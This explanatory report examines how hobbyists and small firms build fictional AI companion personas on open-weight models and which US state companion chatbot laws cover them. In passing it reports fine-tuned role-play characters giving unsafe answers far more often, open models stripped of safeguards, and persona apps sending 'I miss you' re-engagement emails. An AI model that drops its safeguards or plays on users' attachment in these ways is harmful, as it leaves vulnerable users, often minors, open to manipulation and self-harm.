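# Governing fictional AI personas built by small developers on open-weight models

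## How small developers build and distribute AI personas

An AI persona is a named character, with a personality and a history, that someone has instructed or trained a language model to play. Some personas are game masters or figures from fiction. Others act as a friend or a partner. Legislators usually call these companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations, though the exact definition varies by statute. The best-known services, such as Character.AI and Replika, belong to sizeable companies. But a hobbyist or a firm of one or two people can now build much the same thing, because several AI developers publish models that anyone may download, alter and run.

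Lawmakers are concerned that users may come to depend on a character, that many users are minors, and that a character may encourage self-harm or reinforce a false belief. Reported cases prompted each of these concerns. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represented a bereaved mother in a case against Character.AI, says she has heard from hundreds of people and families about all these kinds of harm.

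Fictional AI personas built on open-weight models are hard to govern because different people and organisations make the parts. One organisation trains the model, someone else writes the character, a volunteer writes the chat software, and a small company may sell access to the result. They may live in different countries, and some are known only by a username. Suppose a hypothetical persona called Mira tells her users that she is conscious and that she loves them. The legal options for dealing with Mira depend on which of these people are within the law's reach, which in turn depends on how they built her.

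### From a downloaded model to a character who remembers

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training is the expensive process that finds these numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter under the terms of its licence. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish "open-weight" from "open source", since many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. They also stress that a release cannot be undone, because copies continue to circulate. The model developer, meaning the organisation that trained and released the model, therefore cannot withdraw it as the provider of a closed model can. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues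 (2026) point out that the developer also often has no practical means to monitor, detect or remedy what others do with the weights.

Running the model file to produce text is called inference. A user can do this locally with free programs such as llama.cpp or Ollama, or pay for hosted inference, where a company runs the model on its own machines and sends back the text. Hosts charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Hosted inference takes minutes to set up. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to hundreds of different models, lists the steps in *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*: the user creates a key, which works as a password for software, enters it in a chat program, and picks a model from the list.

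Developers usually give a model a role through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software puts before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. For a persona, most of that block is the character file, which hobbyists call a card. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a research project on role-play evaluation, uses 300 cards with nine fields: character, identity, personality, speaking style, likes and dislikes, background, current scene, example dialogue and interaction guidelines. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, adds rules for how the character reacts to specific events and a list of facts the character does not know. Its engine copies the card word for word into every prompt. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) documents the web form through which Character.AI collects similar material: a name, a tagline, a description, a definition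 and the character's opening greeting.

Mira's card might be a page long. It would contain a line saying she is conscious, another saying she loves the person she is talking to, and a few sample exchanges in which she says both things. A model that follows instructions well can play her with little more than this.

Mira would still forget everyone she talks to, because chatting does not change the model's weights. The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the software has to send it the card and the conversation so far with each new message. All of this text has to fit within a limit called the context window. Featherless lists one role-play model, *WendyHoang/roleplay-model*, with a window of about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 English words. If Mira's card takes 800 tokens, her next reply 300, and some saved notes 400, that leaves 2,500 for the conversation. This is enough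 for about 25 messages of 100 tokens each, and the oldest drops out when the twenty-sixth arrives.

Stored memory gets round this. The software keeps notes outside the model (the user has a sister named Ana, the new job starts on Monday) and pastes those relevant to the current message into the prompt beside the card, so Mira seems to remember them. Some programs also let users write their own notes in a "lorebook" and add an entry to the prompt when its topic comes up. Hosted services often charge for memory. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) report in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that many platforms sell subscribers a larger context window.

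A user who has the card and the notes can move them elsewhere, since both are plain text. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, found that many participants had decided to move their companions from ChatGPT to rival services when guardrails and updates changed how the companions behaved, and that one went to a local model.

If instructions aren't enough, a builder can change the model's weights. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a comparatively small set of examples, here conversations in Mira's voice, until it speaks as her without a card. This costs far less than training from scratch, and merging costs less still. *Model Merging* (2026) describes people combining existing models into new ones on consumer hardware. The simplest method is a weighted average, in which each new weight is λ times its value in one model plus (1 − λ) times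 its value in the other, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The model in the Featherless listing is a merge. Its maker gave each of 363 blocks of weights its own ratio, and started from a model that was itself a merge of two others. Finding out who made such a model therefore requires tracing its family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) draws these trees for the 1.86 million models it analyses on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models.

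Altering a model this way can weaken the safeguards its developer trained in. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 questions from a safety benchmark to characters on 16 platforms, and an automated judge rated 65.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with an average of 17.7% for ordinary models. They suspect that both the fine-tuning and the role-play contribute, but their test does not separate the two. They also asked each question in a new chat, so the results may not hold for a romance that continues for months.

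### Hardware and cost

The graphics card's memory limits which models people can run at home. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 13 billion parameters takes 26 gigabytes. Quantisation rounds every weight to fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model takes 6.5 gigabytes plus some working space. According to the personal blog youngju.dev (2026), quantisation and consumer cards such as the RTX 3090 and 4090 let people run 13-billion-parameter models at home. Both cards have 24 gigabytes of memory.

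A good gaming computer can run a decent Mira, but not the best one. In *r/localLlama + r/localLLM + r/sillytavernAI preferred models list*, swyxio (2026) lists BlackSheep-Large, a community role-play model of about 27 billion parameters, at 29.5 gigabytes in 8-bit form. That is too large for either card, though a 4-bit version would fit. The list also includes two models of 123 billion parameters, one of which hobbyists prize for the quality of its output. That model would need more than 60 gigabytes even at 4 bits, and swyxio calls it impractical for casual local use.

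Renting access to a hosted model is cheap enough that many people will not bother to run one themselves. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, reports a median cost across types of task of $0.73 per million tokens. By late 2025 the average request was about 5,400 tokens, counting both prompt and reply, so one reply would cost about 0.4 cents. Some models on OpenRouter are free.

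### Mira in five forms

Developers can deliver the same character to users in five ways, and the differences between these ways matter more to regulators than the character's personality.

As a character file, Mira is a page of text on a sharing site and does nothing until someone loads her into a model. Writing her takes no computer skills. The research company Graphika observes that people with no technical knowledge can create and release a ready-to-chat bot on the big character platforms.

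Mira can be a fine-tuned model, a set of weights trained to respond as her and posted on Hugging Face or a similar site. The person who trained her need not run anything, because users may download the weights or a commercial host may offer them, as Featherless does with WendyHoang's model.

A chat front end is free software that loads a persona's character file and connects it to a model the user chooses. People who run their own set-up usually use SillyTavern. Its developers supply the program, while conversations pass between the user's machine and the chosen model.

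In a hosted app, a small company offers the persona through a website or phone app. It picks the model, writes the system prompt, stores the memories and collects the payments. Most duties in US state laws fall on the operator, the person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to users, and a company running a hosted app clearly fits that definition.

Private local use means one person running Mira on their own computer, for themselves. Once the downloads finish, Mira works without an internet connection.

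| Form of Mira | Who makes it | Who controls the running system | Who can see the conversations | Who earns money | Who could switch her off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character file | An author, often under a username | Whoever loads the file into a model | The user and any service that runs the chat; the author cannot | Often nobody; sometimes the sharing site | The sharing site can delete its copy, but other copies survive |
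| Fine-tuned model | A hobbyist or small team, on top of a model developer's work | Whoever runs the weights: a user or a commercial host | The user, and the host if there is one | A host that charges for inference | The repository and the host can each drop her; downloaded weights still work |
| Chat front end | Software developers, often volunteers | The user, together with the chosen model provider | The user, plus the provider if the model is remote | The model provider | The provider can cancel the user's key; the user can then connect another model |
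| Hosted app | A small company or one developer | The company | The company, and potentially its suppliers | The company and its suppliers | The company, or a supplier or app store that withdraws its service |
| Private local use | The user, from other people's parts | The user | The user | Nobody, once the hardware is paid for | The user |

Some products fit more than one of these rows. Minh Luong, a London developer, built the open-source platform OpenCharacter so that users could bring their own models, including open models whose safeguards others had removed. It is therefore a hosted app that, like a front end, lets users choose the model. Luong ran it alone until an undisclosed buyer took it over, and he told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it now has 100,000 users. The first 10,000 came through comments on Reddit and a few paid TikTok influencers. The average user spent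 about half an hour a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Luong could read the chats, most of which were romantic or sexual role-play, and called people's uses of the platform "quite disturbing". Users skewed young, but the platform collected no data on age.

Seewa AI is a smaller and more typical hosted app. Noé Campo built it alone in Paris in three weeks and launched it in March 2026. By the time he spoke to the Bureau, it had nearly 400 users, around 5,000 messages and roughly $100 a month in recurring revenue. Free users get ten messages a day, and subscriptions cost $12.49 or $24.99 a month. If Campo paid the OpenRouter median for inference, all the messages together would have cost him about $20, which helps explain why people start such businesses. When a user hasn't written for several days, an automated system sends an email that draws on their last conversation.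 The sample the Bureau quotes opens with "I miss you". The site promised users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but Campo reads them in what he calls his back office.

### The size of the scene

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey, found that 20.2% of people in Britain had tried an AI companion. Of those, 44% used one about once a week or more, or roughly 9% of the whole sample. Most people who have tried a companion probably did so on a large platform. Wei and colleagues, using an online index of AI sites, list more than 100 million monthly visits each for Character.AI and Janitor AI, 34.4 million for SpicyChat and 10.6 million for Chub AI. Botify AI, the last of their 16 platforms, had about half a million.

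Wei and colleagues report that a single platform can hold hundreds of thousands of characters, and one archive of character cards copied from Janitor AI, now free to download, contains 190,000. Role-play models are harder to count. Özcan and colleagues found more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, but most have no special connection with role-play. One hobbyist's collection of role-play, creative-writing and uncensored models has 281 entries, so the total is at least that and probably much higher.

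Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimate that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens used with open-weight models on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025. Programming came second at 15–20%. Open-weight models carried about a third of OpenRouter's traffic at the time. The 52% is the best figure available, but it should be quoted with some care. It rests on an automatic classifier that looked at about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount, and read no more than the first 1,000 characters of each. The role-play category covers dungeon adventures and fan fiction as well as AI girlfriends. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were classified as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult content. The share of tokens also differs from the share of users, because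 a front end resends the character card and chat history with every message, so one devoted user can account for a great many tokens.

Newer OpenRouter figures suggest that the habit has lasted. In the company's *Roleplay Rankings* for 2026, Janitor AI accounts for 31.2 billion tokens, SillyTavern for 8.53 billion and Chub AI for 4.1 billion. In December 2026, versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Hy4 flash led the weekly list of models for role-play. Both come from families with earlier open-weight releases. The leading models change every few months, according to the investor Tunguz's analysis of OpenRouter data, and users can switch models without editing the character file.

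OpenRouter's data exclude private local use. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models are the ones people most often run for themselves, so total use of them may have grown even though their share on the platform was falling. Cristina López G, a former Graphika analyst, told the Bureau that some users now form communities to teach one another how to build chatbots free of legislation and any safeguards.

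## Which persona makers the US companion chatbot laws cover

Some people who build chatbots to avoid legislation may never have been subject to it. The companion chatbot laws that US states have passed since 2025 place their duties on an "operator", and each law defines that word for itself. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen) says the laws share a rule that whoever makes the bot available to users must comply, whichever company's model it runs on. This rule is easy to apply to Character.AI but harder to apply to Mira, because the person who wrote her character file, the person who fine-tuned her, the developers of the chat software and the company running the model each make something available.

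### Twelve laws, most of them not yet in force

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws at the start of September. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027, with Colorado and Washington starting on January 1 and Nebraska on July 1. Most of the rules that might apply to Mira are therefore not yet in effect in December 2026.

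Other counts are higher. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, found that 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states that passed companion laws in 2026 alone, while only 10 of the 12 on Tobey and colleagues' list date from that year. The counts probably differ because people define companion laws differently. Tobey and colleagues, for example, leave out at least eight laws that deal only with mental health chatbots.

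Governor Newsom signed California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. Its central demand is that operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It also defines "operator" differently from the 2025 law, and the difference matters for hobbyists.

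### What makes a chatbot a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, respond in an adaptive and human-like way, and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, so the maker's intentions matter little. A notice saying that Mira is fiction, for entertainment only, would not take her outside it.

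Calling a persona a game would not be enough to exempt it from California's law, which excludes a bot that is a feature of a video game only if its replies stick to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A dungeon master running on an ordinary open-weight model will discuss all of these if a player brings them up, so its developer would have to restrict the model to qualify. Much of the role play on OpenRouter is of this kind.

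It is unclear whether Mira can sustain a relationship over several interactions if her software saves no notes and every chat begins from her card alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) warns that what counts as "sustained" may be subjective, and that makers of general-purpose products in particular may not know whether the law covers them. Mira's maker could argue that the law doesn't cover her because she has no memory of earlier chats. Few companies will want to rely on that argument, though, because memory is one of the features they charge for.

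The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but leaves out the social needs requirement, so a chatbot qualifies if it gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. A general assistant with a good memory could qualify, and Mira certainly would.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is narrower. It defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting friendship, romance or similar relationship by doing all three of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions on emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's law also refers to remembering users and starting conversations unasked.

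A persona like Mira clearly has stored memory and personal conversation, but it is less clear whether it asks unprompted questions. The Oregon Legislative Assembly defined these as questions "that are not direct responses to user input", which can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a question is unprompted only if the software sends it when the user has written nothing, as Seewa AI does when it emails someone who has been away for several days. A Mira that only replies would then fall outside the Oregon law altogether. On a wider reading, any emotional question the user did not invite counts, such as when Mira answers a message about dinner and then asks whether the user is still upset about a sister. Even Seewa's email might not count, because it opens with "I miss you", which is a statement, and the definition covers only questions.

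The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) regulates any "conversational artificial intelligence service", meaning an AI application, web interface or program that the public can access and that mainly simulates human conversation. The bill does not mention relationships. Tobey and colleagues find similarly broad wording in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho and Iowa. Eichen's broadest group includes Colorado, Idaho and Iowa, but not Connecticut.

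JCOTS gives the best argument for defining chatbots broadly. It concluded that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company makes no sense as policy, because the harms come from the underlying language model and from design features that both kinds of product share. But a broad definition also covers a lot of harmless software, so legislators need a long list of exemptions, of which Nebraska has seven. For Mira, the broad wording removes any dispute over whether she is a companion, leaving the questions of whether the general public can reach her and who made that possible.

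### Who counts as an operator

California's 2025 law defines an operator as anyone who gives users in the state access to a companion chatbot platform. The California Legislature defined that platform as "a platform that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", which leaves the word "platform" itself undefined. Adam's Law omits the word and defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state" (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). It uses the earlier law's definition of a companion chatbot, so the two California laws cover the same chatbots but slightly different sets of operators.

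The Washington State Legislature also dropped the platform requirement, and added anyone who "controls access" to the chatbot. This could cover companies that run models for other people's software. Such a host controls access to a model, since it can cancel a user's key, but it less clearly controls access to a companion chatbot, because it may know nothing about Mira beyond the text that arrives with each message.

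Oregon's law defines an operator as a person who "controls or makes" a companion or a companion platform available to users in the state. It defines a platform broadly, as a website, app or any other mix of software and hardware that "allows or facilitates operation of and interaction with" a companion. Nebraska's law covers a person who makes a conversational service available to the public. It exempts mobile app stores and search engines that only provide access, but does not mention model repositories or sites for sharing characters.

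Giving Mira away for free makes little difference to whether these laws apply, because none of these definitions refers to a price, a sale or a business. Nebraska's "person" can be a human being or a legal entity, and Washington's operator can be "any person", so a student who puts Mira on a website as a hobby can be an operator in both states. Washington enforces its law through its consumer protection act, a statute about trade and commerce, and the hobbyist's best counterargument is that a gift is neither. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Washington State Legislature declared that every violation is an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce.

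These laws can also cover developers who live abroad, at least on paper. The California, Washington and Oregon definitions depend on where the users are, not where the developer is. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI from Paris, would become an operator under California's law with his first user there. Nebraska's definition refers only to "the public" and specifies no location, though a court would presumably require some link to Nebraska. Whether a state can enforce its law against a one-person company in Paris is a much harder question.

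### Mira under four statutes

The table applies the four definitions to Mira's five forms. "Covered" means the law's wording clearly applies to the person named in the first column. "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could argue either side. Three of the four laws have not yet taken effect, so these results are based on the laws' wording, not on court interpretations.

| Form of Mira, and the person in question | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | Nebraska LB 525 |
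|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character file: its author | Outside | Outside as a text file; arguable if she is live on a chat site | Outside as a text file; arguable if she is live on a chat site | Outside as a text file; arguable if she is live on a chat site |
| Fine-tuned model: whoever posts the weights | Outside | Arguable | Outside, since weights alone have no memory | Arguable |
| Chat front end: its developers | Arguable | Arguable, but weak | Covered if Mira has all three features | Arguable |
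| Hosted app: the company | Covered | Covered | Covered if Mira has all three features | Covered |
| Private local use: the user | Outside | Outside | Outside, though the wording is loose | Outside |

A character file is not a "system" in any ordinary sense. California defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, which a page of text about Mira cannot do. Washington's definition requires machine learning, and Nebraska's requires an application, a web interface or a program. An author who only posts the page on a sharing site is therefore outside all four laws.

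Many authors also publish a character on a big platform, where strangers can talk to it immediately. The platform is plainly an operator. Under SB 243 the author is not, because she makes no platform available. But in Washington, in Oregon and under Adam's Law, an operator can be someone who makes the chatbot itself available, and in the everyday sense of the words, an author who publishes a character does that.

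The best reason to think a persona's author is not an operator is that the law gives operators duties she may be unable to carry out. Washington requires operators to detect users who express suicidal thoughts, refer them to crisis services and publish the number of referrals. An author who cannot see the conversations can do none of this. Courts normally read a definition alongside the rest of the statute, which here suggests that the operator is the platform. The argument is good but not conclusive, particularly where an author has a large following and the platform shares its revenue with her.

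Fine-tuned weights come closer to being a chatbot because they encode Mira's way of speaking, but they have no interface and can't respond until someone else's software loads them. Oregon's law should not cover them, because it requires a companion to retain information from earlier sessions, and a model on its own retains nothing. Washington and Nebraska have no memory requirement, so a state lawyer could argue that a model trained to be Mira is effectively a companion chatbot, since anybody can download and run it in a few minutes. The fine-tuner could reply, probably more persuasively, that weights are not a chatbot until someone combines them with other software, and that a file of numbers is not a "computer program".

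That could change if a court or legislature treated the weights themselves as the product. If she puts up a demo page where visitors can chat with Mira, the argument no longer holds, because she is then running a small hosted app.

Adam's Law slightly weakens her position in California. From July 2027, her lack of a platform will no longer keep her from being an operator, and her only defence there will be that she has no interface.

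The laws are more likely to cover companies that host persona models than the people who fine-tune them. A company such as Featherless that lets customers chat with a persona model supplies the working system, so it fits the wording of the Washington and Nebraska laws much better than the fine-tuner does. If it sells access only to programmers who build their own products, Nebraska's exemption for developers' tools may protect it.

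A chat front end such as SillyTavern is the hardest of the five to classify. It fits California's definition almost word for word, since it allows a user to engage with companion chatbots. But the law also requires the operator to stop a chatbot "on its companion chatbot platform" from engaging with users unless a suicide protocol is in place, which presupposes an operator who can stop it. The volunteers who write a front end have no connection to the copies running on other people's computers and cannot even tell how many there are.

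Washington's wording fits a front end less well, because the front end's developers supply neither the character nor the model. Whether Nebraska's law applies depends on whether a program that passes messages to an AI is itself an "artificial intelligence software application". The developers have more reason to worry about Oregon's law, which makes anyone who offers a platform that "facilitates operation of and interaction with" a companion an operator. SillyTavern plainly does this for whatever character the user loads. The developers could still argue that a given Mira does not ask unprompted emotional questions, but whether she does depends on a card they did not write and a model they did not choose.

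Private local use is outside all four laws, for slightly different reasons. Nebraska's law requires that the general public have access to the chatbot. California defines an operator as someone who makes a platform available to a user, which does not naturally describe a person talking to her own computer. The Washington State Legislature limits "user" to people who are "not an operator, developer, or agent thereof". If the person running Mira at home counts as Mira's operator or developer, there is no user for the law to protect, and if she is only a user, she has no duties under it.

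Oregon's wording is less clear, but courts are unlikely to apply it to someone who controls a companion and is its only user, since the phrase that begins "controls or makes" ends with "available to users in this state". On a literal reading, "controls or makes" could cover anyone who controls a companion, and even its only user would have to publish a suicide protocol on a website.

The answer may change once a second person uses the persona. Suppose a father runs Mira on a computer at home and lets his teenage daughter chat with it from her phone. Nebraska's law does not apply, because the general public has no access. Washington's law may still cover him, because he has made a companion chatbot available to a user and the law's definition does not exempt families or small groups of friends. The same goes for somebody who connects Mira to a private chat group. Prosecutors are unlikely to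 take an interest in either case, but the people involved would be relying on that rather than on an exemption in the law.

### No general exemption for small or open-source developers

None of the four statutes sets a minimum revenue, staff size or number of users, and none mentions open-source software or open weights. A company as small as Seewa AI is therefore an operator, just as Character.AI is.

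Adam's Law eases one requirement for smaller operators. According to GovBuddy, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year don't have to commission the law's independent child safety audits until January 1, 2032. Nearly all operators fall below that threshold, but they must still follow the other rules. Unless the legislature amends the law, from 2032 even a one-person company that admits children will need an outside audit every two years, which could easily cost more than the company earns. Adam's Law also excludes colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff, but these exclusions don't help persona makers.

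The evidence is thinner for the remaining states. Tobey and colleagues report that every law except Hawaii's has exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow functions. They mention no exception for small companies or open-source projects in any of the twelve laws, but their comparison is short and could have missed one. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August, but the parts that Tobey and colleagues describe concern protections for minors and do not clarify who counts as an operator.

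Nebraska's exemption for developers and researchers comes closest to an open-source exemption. It applies to a program "primarily designed and marketed" for their use. A tool like llama.cpp, which only runs models, has a good claim to the exemption. SillyTavern has a weak one, because most of its users want to chat with characters. So does a fine-tuned Mira advertised on its download page as a loving girlfriend. Rewriting that page in the language of research would change only the marketing, and the exemption also depends on the design. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026), the bill that became Colorado's law, contained a similar clause when legislators introduced it.

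Nebraska also exempts a feature inside an application that is not itself a conversational service. If a developer puts Mira into a diary or a fitness tracker, she may fall outside the law even though she says the same things. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), drafted for a committee, limits this kind of exemption to features not designed to simulate emotional companionship. Under that wording, putting Mira into a diary would not exempt her.

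Unlike the rest of Nebraska's law, its protections for minors apply only to "account holders" who the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, are under 18. A free site that lets people chat without an account or profile has no account holders, so its operator has no additional duties to minors under the law.

### Nebraska's shield for model developers

Of the four statutes, only Nebraska's has a clause protecting the organisation that trained the underlying model. Under that clause, the act creates no liability for the developer of an AI model when a third-party operator's system breaks the rules, but only if the third party built the system "to provide a conversational artificial intelligence service for such developer". The clause may therefore not protect an open-weight developer whose model others use for their own services.

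Read literally, those last three words limit the shield to a company that has someone else build a chatbot on its behalf. A company that publishes weights for anyone to take is not protected, because the person who builds Mira on those weights is working for herself. This would be a strange result, since a company that commissions a chatbot has more control over it than one that has never heard of it, and needs the shield less. The drafters probably meant to protect developers whose models other people use.

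The words "for such developer" were already in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), from which the act comes, so the earlier text does not settle what they mean. The act changed the bill's "third party" to "third-party operator". If anything, this makes the literal reading more awkward, since an operator offers its service to the public and is less naturally a contractor working for somebody else. Both versions also omit the word "Safety" from the act's name in the same sentence, so another drafting mistake is plausible.

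The developer of an open-weight model may not need the clause's protection, because the act's duties fall on operators, and a company that only releases weights has probably not made a conversational service available to anyone. The clause matters when a developer's position is less clear, for example when the developer also sells hosted access to the model. It might also help Mira's fine-tuner. The act does not define "developer", so someone who has retrained a model could claim to be the developer of the result when another person puts it online.

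A different change matters more to small companies. Under LB 1185, an operator was a person who "develops and makes available" a service, so a company that put someone else's Mira on a website could have argued that it was not an operator because it had not developed her. The Nebraska Legislature removed "develops and", so that argument is no longer available. Colorado's law closes the same gap by covering both those who develop a service and make it publicly available and those who simply offer one, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

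### How industry shaped the exemptions

Nebraska's exemptions resemble those in several other states. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that all six followed the structure of Oregon's bill, with similar additions. Five exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could benefit companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also restricted who could sue and were carefully worded on when an operator counts as knowing that a user is a minor. All of these states except Arizona now have a law on the list by Tobey and colleagues.

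Google had said it supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and a Google representative proposed changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, told Transformer that this was a familiar method in which lobbyists supply whole bills and then arrange a show of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry association whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google had been consistent about what it wanted and had worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions, so the lawmakers' reasons for them remain largely unknown.

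Bagchi objected to the Hawaii bill's rules on recognising minors, although critics saw the same rules as a loophole for the industry. He argued that companies cannot verify a user's age without invading privacy, and the association feared that the bill would push them to try.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal rules that would require disclaimers saying chatbots are not sentient and would ban gamified rewards. Nebraska's law restricts both claims of sentience and unpredictable rewards where minors are concerned, but so does Oregon's, which Transformer treats as the model from which the other bills depart. So although Google favoured these ideas, the overlap doesn't show that it wrote them into any particular statute.

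The accusation is most direct in Colorado, where parents and advocates say Google lobbyists wrote HB26-1263. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* reports their claim but offers no document to prove it. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, asked Governor Polis to veto the bill, saying it protected platforms instead of children. He signed it on May 29. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), by contrast, praises the law as a bipartisan measure that sets baseline safety standards and adds protections for minors.

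In March, Transformer expected Nebraska's LB 1185 to die in committee. A month later, the governor approved a slightly revised version as the second half of LB 525, whose first ten sections regulate the sale of farmers' data.

In March, Google backed a Hawaii bill that exempted chatbots within other services. But the law now in force in Hawaii is the only one of the twelve in which Tobey and colleagues found no exceptions for business chatbots or narrow functions.

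## What covered operators must disclose and do

Suppose two people run Mira as a hosted app, with users in several states. As operators, they have a separate list of duties in each state. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve companion laws require a notice that the chatbot is an AI and a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also add duties towards minors. The pair might build the notice in an afternoon, but creating the protocol and finding out which users are children are much harder.

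### The AI notice

Under SB 243, California's 2025 law, the company must tell users that Mira is an AI only if she would mislead a reasonable person into thinking she is human. Oregon and Nebraska apply much the same test for adults. An app that advertises Mira as an AI girlfriend can argue that she misleads nobody, though the argument weakens if she tells users she is human. The company gains little by avoiding the notice, since a line of text above the chat would meet the requirement. California also requires operators to tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

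New York and Washington require the notice even if no user mistakes the chatbot for a human. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human.

A small company that relies on free legal summaries could get these details wrong. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes a longer New York notice, which also says that the AI is a program unable to feel human emotions. The enacted section doesn't include that statement, and adding it would contradict Mira when she says she loves the user. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* lists hourly reminders for minors and a report to the Oregon Health Authority, but the enrolled act requires reminders every three hours and a report on a public website.

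Besides a notice, Washington's law requires the company to take reasonable measures, whatever the user's age, to stop Mira from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice. The company can start with an instruction in the system prompt, but Mira's character file tells the model to stay in character, and the model may follow the file instead during a love scene. Having software check each reply before the user sees it is more reliable. Mira's claim to be conscious raises a separate problem, since a being could be conscious without being human.

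| State | When the company owes an AI notice | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | If Mira would mislead a reasonable person; always for known minors | None | Every 3 hours, with a prompt to take a break | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Always | At the start (once a day is enough), then every 3 hours | Same as for adults | November 5, 2025 |
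| Washington | Always | At the start, then every 3 hours | At the start, then every hour | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would take her for human; always for minors the company knows of or has reason to suspect | None | Every 3 hours, with a prompt to take a break | January 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska | If she would mislead a reasonable person; always for minor account holders | None | At the start, then every 3 hours, or a permanent disclaimer | July 1, 2027 |
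| Colorado (August draft rules) | Always | At the start each day, then every 3 hours, or a permanent disclaimer; also whenever a user asks | A permanent disclaimer | January 1, 2027 |

If Mira's users spend as much time chatting as OpenCharacter's did, a three-hour reminder would reach only about one in a hundred of them.

Even that assumes all their hours count as one interaction, and neither California nor New York explains when an interaction ends. Someone who chats for two hours, cooks dinner and comes back for two more might never trigger the reminder. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft the state's attorney general proposed in August, would close this gap by treating an interaction as continuous despite temporary pauses and across different characters. Switching from Mira to another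 persona would therefore not restart the count toward the reminder. The draft also requires permanent disclaimers to be at least as large as the largest text on the screen.

### The self-harm protocol

In California, New York, Washington and Oregon, the company may not offer Mira without a self-harm protocol. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, makes it unlawful to provide a companion that lacks one. Nebraska requires operators to adopt a protocol but does not make it a condition of running the service.

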